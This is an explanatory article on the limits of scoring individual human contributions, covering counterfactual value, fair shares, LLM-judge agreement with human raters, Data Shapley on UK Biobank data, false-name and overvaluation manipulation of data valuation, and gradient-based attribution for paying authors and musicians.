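# Can AI Systems Reliably Assess the Value of Individual Human Contributions?

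## What the value of one person's contribution means, and how a score of it can be tested

A contribution score is a system's numerical estimate of the value of one person's work, data or conduct. Such scores already have consequences. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms average customers' star ratings and may drop a driver whose average falls too low. School districts in the United States have based teachers' pay and dismissals partly on a statistical estimate of how much each teacher raised pupils' test results. Language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, grade essays and exam answers. Researchers have also built methods for tracing an AI model's output to the people whose writing or music it was trained on, so that its developer could pay them. Some proposals would distribute a whole economy's income according to such scores.

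Scoring the value of one person's contribution involves two difficulties, whatever software is used. First, "value" has several meanings, and a score that gets one of them right may get another badly wrong. Second, checking a score requires something to compare it with, and for most kinds of work that is other people's opinion.

### Four things a score may aim at

A score may aim to measure the counterfactual difference a person made, meaning what the world would lack if that person had done nothing. This difference can be very small even for excellent work. In 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University independently worked out the structure of the same protein complex. Hill and Stein (2025) use the case to introduce their study of 1,611 such races, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Irvine made its structure public two months before Leiden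 did, and the Leiden team described the two results as essentially identical. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have waited about two months longer for the structure. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a much less prominent journal and received 39.

A fair share is a part of a joint result, and the shares have to add up to the whole. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, studied how to pay news publishers whose reporting appears in AI-generated answers. They broke articles about one heavily covered war into single facts and comments, and found that 22.4 publishers on average carried each news fact that an answer cited. The reader usually loses nothing if any one of those publishers is removed, so the counterfactual difference is near zero, but the money still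 has to go to somebody. Splitting the payment for each item equally among the publishers that carried it gave established outlets with large newsrooms 42 percent of the total, while paying only the first to report it gave them 46 to 50 percent. Both rules follow from the same model, in which a reader credits each article with whatever is new to her. If she reads the articles in random order, the publishers split the payment equally, and if she reads them in order of publication, the first to report the item gets all of it.

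Experts who judge quality look at the work itself, regardless of what would have happened without it. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) mentions an example from mathematics. In 1735, Leonhard Euler showed that the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6. A later proof, which Johan Wästlund wrote up in 2010, reaches the same result by simple geometry. A referee might well prefer the later proof, even though mathematicians had known the result for 275 years and would still know it without that proof.

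The price someone pays for a contribution can also be far below its value. Most open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is free. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated that writing the widely used part of it again would cost $4.15 billion, and that it is worth $8.8 trillion to users (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to heise online's *Harvard study*, the larger figure is what companies would spend if each had to develop every program for itself. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, thought the Harvard paper fundamentally flawed and noted that the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, had sponsored it. But even a hundredth of $8.8 trillion would be $88 billion, for software that is mostly free. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the people who maintain the software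 keep only a small fraction of the benefit they create, mainly through reputation, consulting work and paid add-ons.

The two Harvard figures also differ by a factor of about 2,000, and both are counterfactual. The smaller is calculated as if somebody rewrote the code once and shared it, and the larger as if nobody shared anything. Anyone scoring a counterfactual difference has to decide first what would have happened instead.

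### Why joint work has no obvious division

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), using the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. The weight they load in a day is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much each man produced. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production, where the output is not a sum of separate outputs. Their solution was the firm, in which somebody watches the workers, pays them, and keeps what is left over, and so has a reason to watch carefully. This gets people paid, but the watcher observes effort and behaviour rather than each worker's separate output, which still does not exist.

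The difficulty would remain even with better data. Suppose we fully know the value function, which gives the amount any group of contributors produces together. Anna and Ben make a product worth 100. An obvious way to value Anna's contribution is her leave-one-out value, which is how much the joint result would lose in value if she left and Ben stayed.

| | Anna alone | Ben alone | Both | Leave-one-out value of each | Sum |
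|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product needs both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Either would have sufficed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the two values add up to twice the value that exists, so nobody could pay both in full. In the bottom row, they add up to zero, although the product is worth 100. The protein race was close to the case in the bottom row.

Crediting each person with the value they added when they joined does no better, because the result depends on who joined first. The second person to join adds all 100 when the product needs both, and the first does when either would have sufficed. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over every possible order. It gives each person 50 in both rows, so the shares add up to 100, but it no longer shows whether Anna was indispensable or superfluous.

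Dividing credit so that the shares add up to the total value can still push people towards worse work. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider a creator who can reach the same result by different routes. Say she can build on a colleague's code, which yields a product worth 100 but leaves all the credit with the colleague, or write her own version, which yields a product worth 1. A fair rule gives her 0 credit for the better route and 1 for the worse one, so she takes the worse one. They proved that every rule has this problem if it hands out exactly the total value, gives nothing to people who add nothing by any route, and gives no extra credit for overlapping contributions. Such a rule cannot take into account the routes people did not take.

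The example is extreme because the creator's only contribution to the better product is the decision to make it that way, which the value function leaves out. One way around the theorem is to give everyone who could have contributed by some route an equal part of the total. The creator's part is then largest when the total is largest, but people are also paid for work that nobody used.

### Four tests of a score

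*Reliability* is how closely a score repeats when the same work is assessed again. It is the easiest property to measure, but the weakest evidence that the score is right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested LLM judges, which are large language models that grade or compare pieces of work. They point out that a judge which always preferred the first of two answers would be perfectly reliable. Two of the models they tested had a reliability above 0.95 and still favoured answers in one position by more than ten percentage points.

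*Validity* is how well a score tracks the value it is supposed to measure, so it depends on which of the four meanings of value is intended. A citation count may measure attention fairly well but counterfactual difference poorly, as the Irvine and Leiden papers illustrate.

*Resistance to manipulation* matters once people are paid according to the score. One measure is the manipulation gain, which is a contributor's payment after gaming the score divided by the payment for honest behaviour. Someone who would earn 100 honestly but gets 150 by gaming the score has a gain of 1.5. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart expressed the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. For example, the number of lines a programmer writes may be a tolerable guide to work done, but it becomes a worse guide once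 the programmer's pay depends on it.

*Bias* is a systematic difference in scores between groups or kinds of work that are equally valuable. It is usually hard to prove because the groups' work may not be equally valuable. The protein races largely avoid this problem because both teams solve the same structure. Hill and Stein found that a well-known laboratory received 65 percent of the two papers' citations when it beat an obscure one, while an obscure laboratory received only 46 percent when it beat a well-known one. Some of that gap could reflect better writing or fuller analysis in the well-known laboratory's paper.

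### Measuring agreement between two assessors

Most of the evidence on validity is an agreement figure, which measures how well a machine's assessments match a person's on the same items. Two such statistics are very common.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two assessors order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. It doesn't measure the size of the gaps between items, so it is risky to rely on when dividing money, though fine for picking the ten best applications. Suppose three contributors' work is worth 1, 2 and 3, and a system scores it 1, 2 and 97. The rank correlation is 1, but if payment is proportional to score, the third contributor gets 97 percent of the money instead of half.

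For verdicts that fall into categories, such as pass and fail, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 80 percent of scripts, and they agree on 80 percent of the scripts. If each had passed 80 percent at random, both would pass a script 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

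The same raw agreement can also be further above chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical text, cites a study with 80 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies chance agreement of only about 51 percent. A percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without also knowing each side's rate of yes answers.

### Human judgment as the yardstick

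Most AI scores are compared with people's judgments because no instrument measures the value of an essay, a research paper or one programmer's part in a large project. A few systems predict something that can be observed later, such as pupils' test results. For the rest, developers average human ratings and treat the average as the truth.

Disagreement among human raters limits what a comparison with their ratings can show. An average rating is part opinion about the item and part noise, such as one rater's mood or another's habit of never giving top marks. Even a perfect predictor could match only the opinion. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derived the resulting ceiling for ordinary correlation, which uses the scores rather than their order. The ceiling equals the square root of the correlation between two similar panels rating the same items. Cumlin tested this by splitting existing ratings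 in half. On one collection of speech recordings the halves correlated at 0.80, so a perfect predictor of either half could reach about 0.89. On another they correlated at 0.28, which puts the ceiling near 0.53. A program that reached 0.50 there would look mediocre, though it would almost match the highest correlation those ratings allow. More ratings per item raise the ceiling, as the formula in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) shows.

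How much people disagree varies a lot from item to item, and an overall figure hides this. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings of software work. In one set, six people had rated 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change to code, from 0 to 4. The highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points on nearly half the messages. He, Shan and colleagues argue that a machine's agreement with the pooled rating means little unless we know how a person would do on the same test. So they compared each human rater with the median of the others. By this standard, the best LLM judge from each of the original studies fell below the humans overall.

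When researchers select items because raters disagree on them, the selection lowers those raters' agreement and makes anyone outside the selection look better by comparison. A model seemed to outperform people on some of the most disputed items, but when He and colleagues put a human in the model's place on disputed code summaries selected this way, the human showed the same apparent advantage.

How closely models agree with people also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five models and three people scored the same answers on three criteria. The models agreed with the people 88 percent as much as the people agreed with each other on how well an answer did its task, and 58 and 66 percent as much on two more subjective criteria.

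*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that two groups of raters can differ by more than noise, whereas the discussion so far has treated human opinion as a single target measured with noise. Three experts and five crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. An LLM judge's scores correlated at about 0.55 with the experts' average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' average. The crowdworkers were not clicking at random, because a single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The LLM judge was not at fault either, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than its scores did.

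Narayanan could not establish why the panels diverged. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, had seen one another's first scores before settling on their final ones, which may explain part of the difference. The result also comes from a single dataset. But correcting for noise would not have revealed the problem, because each panel was reliable when taken separately. Two developers could truthfully report correlations with human judgment of 0.55 and 0.04 for the same program.

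## Data Shapley: paying people for the data that trains a model

A system can score some contributions without asking for anyone's opinion. Suppose patients supply their medical records and a developer trains a program on them to predict disease. The developer can measure how often the program is right about patients whose records were not used in training. Data Shapley divides that performance among the people who supplied the records. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced the method in *What is your data worth?* for programs that learn from labelled examples. They gave fair compensation for personal data as one reason to develop it.

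Data Shapley applies the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, to training data. A Data Shapley score is therefore a fair share in the sense of the previous section. The score is measured in points of accuracy, or another performance measure the developer chooses, so somebody still has to decide how much money a point is worth.

### The formula and a worked case

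The value function v works as follows. For any group S of contributors, the developer trains a model on that group's data alone, tests it on a fixed set of cases kept out of training (the validation set), and records the result as v(S). With n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, where |S| is the size of S and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups of that size. So the formula averages i's marginal contribution within each group size, then averages across sizes. Averaging over joining orders, as with Anna and Ben, gives the same number and is easier to do by hand.

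In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a program on records from three clinics, A, B and C. A's and B's records are interchangeable, so the program is worth 60 whether the developer uses either set or both. C's records are worth nothing alone but raise the program's value to 100 when added to A's, B's or both.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
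| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |

The leave-one-out values for clinics A, B and C are 0, 0 and 40. C is the only clinic whose removal would hurt the developer, yet it gets the smallest Shapley share. This result is correct, because C's records add nothing until A or B has joined, and the formula reduces C's share accordingly.

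The case for dividing money this way rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if performance is the sum of two scores, such as results on two test patients, each share is the sum of the shares for the two scores.

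Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four. Ghorbani and Zou list the last three and state that these fix the formula up to a constant multiple. That is not quite right, because the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's marginal contribution over all possible groups with equal weight, also satisfies those three. For the clinics, the Banzhaf values are 40, 40 and 30, which add up to 110 and are not proportional to the Shapley values. Of the rules that satisfy those three conditions, only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, which anyone with a fixed budget needs.

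All four conditions concern only the model's performance. If two records improve the model equally, a patient who went through a painful biopsy gets the same as one who filled in a form. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that their framework leaves out privacy and people's personal attachment to their data.

### Estimating the value by shuffling

Three clinics form eight groups, counting the empty one. Thirty clinics form more than a billion, and a thousand patients form about 10³⁰¹. Each group needs its own trained model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Shapley* that computing Shapley values exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. A general shortcut is therefore unlikely to exist.

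Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values with a procedure called truncated Monte Carlo:

1. Put the contributors in a random order.
2. Record the performance of a model with no training data.
3. Add the first contributor's data, train a model, test it, and credit that contributor with the change in performance. Do the same for the second contributor, the third and so on.
4. When performance comes within a small tolerance of what the full data set achieves, stop training and credit everyone left in that order with zero.
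5. Draw a new random order and repeat, keeping a running average of each contributor's credits, until the averages settle.

Step 4, the truncation, saves a lot of computation because the thousandth record usually changes a model far less than the tenth. The tolerance depends on the validation set. If swapping some test cases for others would move the measured accuracy by a point, changes much smaller than that aren't worth measuring. Truncation doesn't always skip the same contributors, because each one comes early in some orders and late in others.

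On artificial data sets of 4 to 14 records, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.984 to 0.995. An exact calculation is impossible in practice for a thousand records, but one can still check whether the estimate repeats, and with few orders it repeats poorly. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) applied the idea to sets of 15 examples that a language model reads before answering. Rankings from two separate batches of ten random orders agreed at only 0.73. More orders would fix that but would require more computation.

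### The UK Biobank experiments

Ghorbani and Zou tried the method on data from real patients in UK Biobank, a research database with health records of about 500,000 people. They trained one model to predict breast cancer and another to predict skin cancer. Each model was trained on 1,000 patients, half of whom later had the diagnosis, with 285 facts about each patient. Both were logistic regressions, a basic kind of statistical classifier, and were small and simple even for 2019. The breast cancer model classified 68.7 percent of new patients correctly and the skin cancer model 56.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

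The values helped predict how removing patients from the training data would affect accuracy. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the most valuable patients first and retrained the model, its accuracy on a separate set of patients fell quickly, while removing the least valuable first raised it. They also trained a second program to estimate a patient's value from the record and used it to choose from 2,000 new patients. Adding the patients it rated highest improved the model faster than adding patients at random.

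The numbers look much weaker as a basis for pay. The skin cancer model beat guessing by 6.4 percentage points, so the average patient's share is 0.0064 points. One more correct prediction among the 1,000 test patients raises accuracy by 0.1 points, about sixteen times that share. With a test set of that size, luck alone can move an accuracy of 56.4 percent by about three points in either direction, so the total to be divided might be anywhere from three to nine points.

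In the next experiment, Ghorbani and Zou computed a value for whole institutions, using data from 22 health centres across the UK. They valued each centre's data on three cancers with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For colon cancer, with 3,180 patients in the training data, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that adding its patients made the model worse on average.

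They attribute this to age, which was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, with older people more likely to develop it. Among Nottingham's patients, the ages of those with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly, so a model trained on them would give age too little weight for patients elsewhere. This hypothesis is fairly weak, because 3,180 patients spread over 22 centres come to about 145 each, and a real age difference can easily fail a significance test in a group that small.

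If the developer paid strictly by value, Nottingham's patients would owe money. Paying them nothing instead would create a shortfall, because the other 21 centres' values add up to more than the total, so the developer would have to reduce everyone else's payments. Yet nothing suggests that anyone in Nottingham supplied a false record. Their records lowered the score because they differed from other patients' records and most of the patients in the test came from other places. A developer building a model for use in Nottingham might want those records.

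A centre's value also depends on the choice of model. Ghorbani and Zou recomputed the centres' values for ten cancers with three common kinds of classifier. For colon cancer, the rank correlations between the three resulting orderings of the 22 centres were 0.47, 0.33 and 0.49. Across all ten cancers, they ranged from −0.17 to 0.80. The same patients' data could rank near the top or near the bottom depending on a technical decision they had no say in. Ghorbani and Zou considered the method more useful for the insight it gives into data, and did not propose paying people exactly by value.

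The payments would also be small for most people. Under the efficiency property, they add up to the model's total value, so a million contributors to a model worth $10 million would get $10 each on average. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) showed that one data owner's value shrinks roughly in proportion to log(I)/I, where I is the number of owners. This assumes that the other owners come from a common population and that performance changes smoothly with the mix of data. Under those assumptions, going from a thousand owners to a million cuts the owner's value by a factor of about 500.

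Under their formula, an owner's value is roughly proportional to the amount of data they supply multiplied by how far that data differs from everyone else's in a direction that improves the model. Data that differs in a harmful direction gets a negative value, which fits the explanation for Nottingham.

### Choices that change the values

Real records have gaps, which a developer has to fill or remove before training. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, tested whether this routine step affects data values. They took nine data sets, removed some of the entries, and handled the gaps in twelve standard ways, such as inserting the average or deleting incomplete rows. With everything else held constant, the rankings changed every time. For a survey on contraceptive use, deleting incomplete columns and filling them in with a common statistical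 method produced rankings with a Kendall correlation, another measure of rank agreement, of 0.32. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings ordered about a third of all pairs of respondents differently.

They also found that records from rarer categories often got lower values. In one set of climate simulations, 91.3 percent had run successfully. The Shapley methods gave the failed runs lower values than the successful ones, even though a program meant to predict failures needs examples of them. A variant of the Shapley value that treats each category separately largely removed the gap. Naggita and LaChance argue against using data values to set prices.

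The direction of such a bias depends on the validation set, so whoever chooses that set has a large say in whose data is worth paying for. Ghorbani and Zou valued face photographs used to train a program that guesses gender. Only 21 percent of the training images showed women, but the images were valued by how much they helped the program on a set balanced by sex and skin colour. The most valuable fifth of the images showed women, and every image with a negative value showed a man. In a separate experiment on hospital readmissions, racial minorities got lower total values as groups, though their small numbers may explain part of the difference.

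A training record's Shapley value depends even on the quality of the test cases. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test cases, as a company might do to protect the privacy of the people in them, and left the training data unchanged. The values of the training records shrank toward zero, and fewer of them were positive. Shen and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new case by looking at the five most similar training cases, because its Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. Credit from each test case goes to its neighbours, and noise changes which training cases those are. Near the border between two categories, helpful and harmful contributions then tend to cancel out, and further away the credit is spread more thinly.

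If a buyer pays a fixed price per unit of value, a noisier validation set lowers the total payment. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that brought the noisy values close to the clean ones on six real data sets. However, it rescales the noisy values to match the spread of the clean values, so someone must already have computed the clean values and could have used them to set the payments.

A provider's value also depends on which of its records happen to be drawn for training. Hospitals often can't release whole databases, so Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, describe a market in which each hospital provides 500 randomly chosen records per request, perhaps out of a million. A second request brings different records and a different value. They measured this variation on a data set of white wines, which they divided among ten imaginary providers. Their figures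 imply that one provider's value typically had a standard deviation of about 0.025 from one draw to the next. The ten values could total at most 1, so the average share was at most 0.1, and a new draw would typically move a provider's payment by at least a quarter of the average share. Averaging over 200 draws instead of 10 removed about 94 percent of the variance in the estimate, and Jia and Pei recommend reporting the remaining uncertainty along with the value.

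### Values and the choice of whose data to keep

A developer with a limited budget may want to keep only the most valuable contributors. In some published tests, picking the records with the highest Data Shapley values clearly beat picking at random, but in others it did no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, used an example to explain why the results differ. Three clients supply data for a model, and the test cases come in equal parts from three sources. In the first scenario, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 each have data from the same two sources, and client 3 has data from the remaining one.

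| Clients whose data the model uses | Performance, first case | Performance, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. A developer who can afford only two clients can pick any pair in the first case but must include client 3 in the second. The Shapley values don't show this difference. Three Shapley values can't preserve all the information in the values of the seven possible groups of clients, and more information is lost as the number of contributors grows. Wang and colleagues proved that, if the value function can be anything, no method that compares two data sets using only their members' Shapley values can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

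This is a worst case, and real value functions are more orderly. Wang and colleagues also showed that Data Shapley selects data perfectly when every record is either good or bad and replacing a bad one with a good one never hurts. That fits Ghorbani and Zou's earlier finding, on three data sets, that it can identify mislabelled examples. Data Shapley is a decent filter for bad data, but much less dependable for choosing among good records that overlap.

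### A version that needs only one training run

Retraining a model thousands of times is feasible for a simple classifier and a few hundred records, but not for a large language model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, introduced In-Run Data Shapley, a method that needs no retraining. A neural network is trained through many small adjustments, each computed from a small batch of examples. In-Run Data Shapley estimates how much each example in a batch changed the model's error on the validation set at that step, and adds up these estimates over the whole run. Its most efficient form adds almost nothing to the training time, which made it possible for the first time to compute such values for the main training stage of a large general-purpose model.

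The original method compares models trained with and without a person's data, whereas the single-run method never trains a model without it. Instead, it approximates each example's effect on a model that everyone else's data has already shaped. The resulting values apply only to that model. This suits a developer who wants to pay people for their contributions to the model it sells, but a second run with the same examples in a different order could give the same person's data a different value.

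The method also has practical limits. The developer must have the validation data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. Anyone who decides afterwards what the model should be good at would have to train it again. The original version also assumes that the model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, a simple procedure, and according to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) it does not carry over directly to Adam, a popular alternative. Finally, the method measures a contributor's effect on the model's average error, but payments to authors and musicians usually depend on their effect on a particular answer or song.

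### One provider posing as several

The experiments so far took the list of contributors as given. Once money depends on the values, people have a reason to change the list. In the clinic example, A could open a second account and submit the same records again, adding no new data. C's share would then be 30, and the three accounts with interchangeable records would get 23.3 each. A's total would rise from 36.7 to 46.7, a manipulation gain of 1.27, while B's share would drop from 36.7 to 23.3.

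Splitting data without copying it can pay even better. Burnat and Davidson (2026) give the simplest case in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. Two providers, A and B, are both indispensable to a result worth 1, so each gets 1/2. If A divides its data between two accounts so that the result requires both of them as well as B, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, and A collects 2/3. In general, when one of n indispensable providers splits into k accounts in this way, it multiplies its payment by nk/(n + k − 1). If one of ten providers splits into three, it gets 2.5 times its honest payment.

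Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can both give every registered account exactly its Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by registering under several names. In the example, any other rule that pays out the full amount and treats interchangeable accounts alike must also give each of the three accounts 1/3, so A still gets 2/3. The Banzhaf value avoids the gain, since A gets 1/2 whether it has one account or two, but after the split it pays out only 3/4 of the total. If the developer scales the payments up to use the whole budget, A gets 2/3 again.

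Burnat and Davidson propose computing Shapley values for clusters of similar examples instead of for accounts. The system compares all submitted examples, links nearly identical ones into clusters, and keeps one copy of any duplicates. It then divides each cluster's value among the accounts that contributed to it. They tested this in a simulated market with eight providers, each holding 60 examples. Under ordinary Data Shapley, a provider that spread duplicates over two accounts earned 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly. With clustering, it earned 0.96 times as much as it would have honestly.

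They proved that the gain disappears if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their representative examples unchanged, and if a provider's share of each cluster's value does not grow with the provider's number of accounts. The second condition rules out the obvious method of dividing a cluster's value equally among its accounts, at least when the cluster includes data from more than one provider.

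Clustering fails when a provider splits its data among accounts without duplicating any of it, because the accounts then have no shared examples to link them. A provider who divided its data among three accounts had a gain of 1.60 without clustering and 1.61 with it. Preventing this requires evidence about who is behind the accounts, such as identity checks. A fee for each account would also help, since each additional account adds less than the one before.

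Clustering can also do harm. When the simulation wrongly linked different providers' data at a rate of 40 percent and divided each cluster equally, the gain rose to 2.46, higher than with no defence. The system links two examples when they are similar enough, and the threshold that works depends on the kind of data. For one set of photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above stopped the manipulation. For a set of news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the gain was back to about 1.78.

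Better software can't solve the problem behind these failures. Two accounts with identical data may belong to one cheat or to two honest people, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. Merging the accounts would make two honest people share one payment, but keeping them separate would pay a cheat twice.

### Cheating while the system measures

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. A central server coordinates the training, and each organisation does its own computing. To calculate Shapley values, the server has the organisations train repeatedly on different subsets of their data, but it can't verify that they do. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) shows how to exploit this.

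The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the results of all these training runs, and a participant can work out the sign of each weight. A good result raises the participant's value if its data makes up a larger share of the subset than of the full data set, and lowers it if the share is smaller. So a cheating participant secretly uses all its data in the runs where a good result raises its value, and feeds in corrupted data in the runs where a good result lowers it. This makes models that rely on its data look good and models that rely on the others' data look bad. The final model doesn't suffer, because the organisations have already trained it.

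Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three participants in three kinds of federated learning. The attacker's Shapley value rose by 139, 106 and 210 percent. Since the shares add up to a fixed total, the other two participants lost whatever the attacker gained, and in the third kind their combined value fell below zero. Leave-one-out values were far easier to inflate, rising by more than 5,000 percent in all three kinds.

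They also designed a defence, Truth-Shapley, which values each organisation using only the runs in which every organisation contributes all its data or none. Every run that includes an organisation's data then counts in its favour, so it has no reason to sabotage any of those runs. In the experiments, the attack gained nothing against Truth-Shapley. The guarantee assumes that each organisation believes its full, honest data set would produce the best model. It also takes the list of organisations as given. Truth-Shapley is an ordinary Shapley value among the organisations, so one that registers twice can still gain in the way Burnat and Davidson describe.

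## Paying authors and musicians by their influence on AI output

A company that sells AI-generated songs or answers could pay contributors separately for each one, so that the money from a waltz goes to the musicians whose recordings shaped it. Data Shapley instead divides up a model's average performance. Paying for each output requires training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model or one of its outputs. Retraining the model without each recording in turn would take far too long, so most methods use gradients. Computing the gradient for one example takes only about as much compute as a single training step on that example.

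### Why similar gradients suggest influence

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Its loss on a piece of text measures how badly it predicts that text. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient for some text and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction, so that the model predicts the text better.

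The step also changes how well the model predicts everything else. Suppose a toy model with two parameters has written a sentence, and the gradient for that sentence is (3, 1).

| Training passage | Its gradient | Score | Effect of a training step of size 0.01 on the sentence's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 | Falls by about 0.07 |
| B | (−1, 3) | 3×(−1) + 1×3 = 0 | Stays about the same |
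| C | (−2, 0) | 3×(−2) + 1×0 = −6 | Rises by about 0.06 |

Passage A gets the credit because learning it made the sentence more likely. The score depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction. If A's gradient were (4, 2), it would point the same way but score 14. Text that the model predicts badly tends to have a long gradient, so this scoring method gives more credit to strange or half-learned text.

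Influence functions, an older statistical tool, go beyond a single training step to estimate how the finished model would change if a passage had counted slightly less. They adjust the comparison of the two gradients using the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. This adjustment discounts changes that would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

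The main obstacle is the size of the gradients. A model with 8 billion parameters has gradients with 8 billion entries, and storing one for each of a million passages would take about 16 million gigabytes. TRAK, a method from 2023, shrinks each gradient by random projection. It gives every entry a random plus or minus sign, adds them all up, and repeats this a few thousand times with new signs, using the same sets of signs for every passage. Multiplying two of the resulting short lists gives nearly the same score, up to scale, as multiplying the full gradients. TRAK also treats the model as linear near its final parameters and usually averages over several trained models because the scores from one are noisy.

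LoGra avoids computing the full gradient. In a neural network layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient for a single word has nearly 17 million entries. Each entry is the product of one number from each of two lists of 4,096, one describing what went into the layer and the other the error passed back to it. LoGra compresses the two lists before multiplying them. If it cuts each one to 64 numbers, it has only 4,096 products to compute.

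### From scores to payments

A proposal for AI music royalties, *Computational Copyright* (2023), turns such scores into money with a simple rule. For each piece of output, the k training examples with the highest scores share the payment equally, and all the others get nothing. An author's share is then

share = average over all pieces of output of (author's examples among the top k) / k

If k is 4 and an author has three of the top four examples for one piece and one of the top four for another, the author's share is (3/4 + 1/4) / 2, or half. The rule pays only for the top examples because small influences are hard to measure reliably. But it pays the same for the most influential example as for the one that barely qualifies, and nothing for the next one down. The author of a long book also supplies more examples than a poet, and so has more chances to reach the top k.

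### Testing the scores by retraining

Nobody can observe how much one novel influenced a sentence, but researchers can test an attribution method's predictions about groups of examples. They draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and train a new model on each. For each model, the method adds up the scores of the examples in its subset to predict how likely the model is to produce a given output. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results. *LoRIF* (2026) used 100 subsets and trained five small language models on each, 500 in total.

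Two models trained on the same subset differ because their starting values and the order of the examples are random, so each subset needs several models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) found that for a common image classifier, this noise caused 3.4 times as much variance as changing the data did. By the paper's formula, even a perfect method would score only about 0.47 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the noise was much smaller, and a perfect method could reach about 0.85 with one model per subset. The paper also showed how to correct for the noise with only two models per subset.

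Most methods still score far below that on language models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text and compared four methods' predictions for 50 passages with the results of 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.39 |
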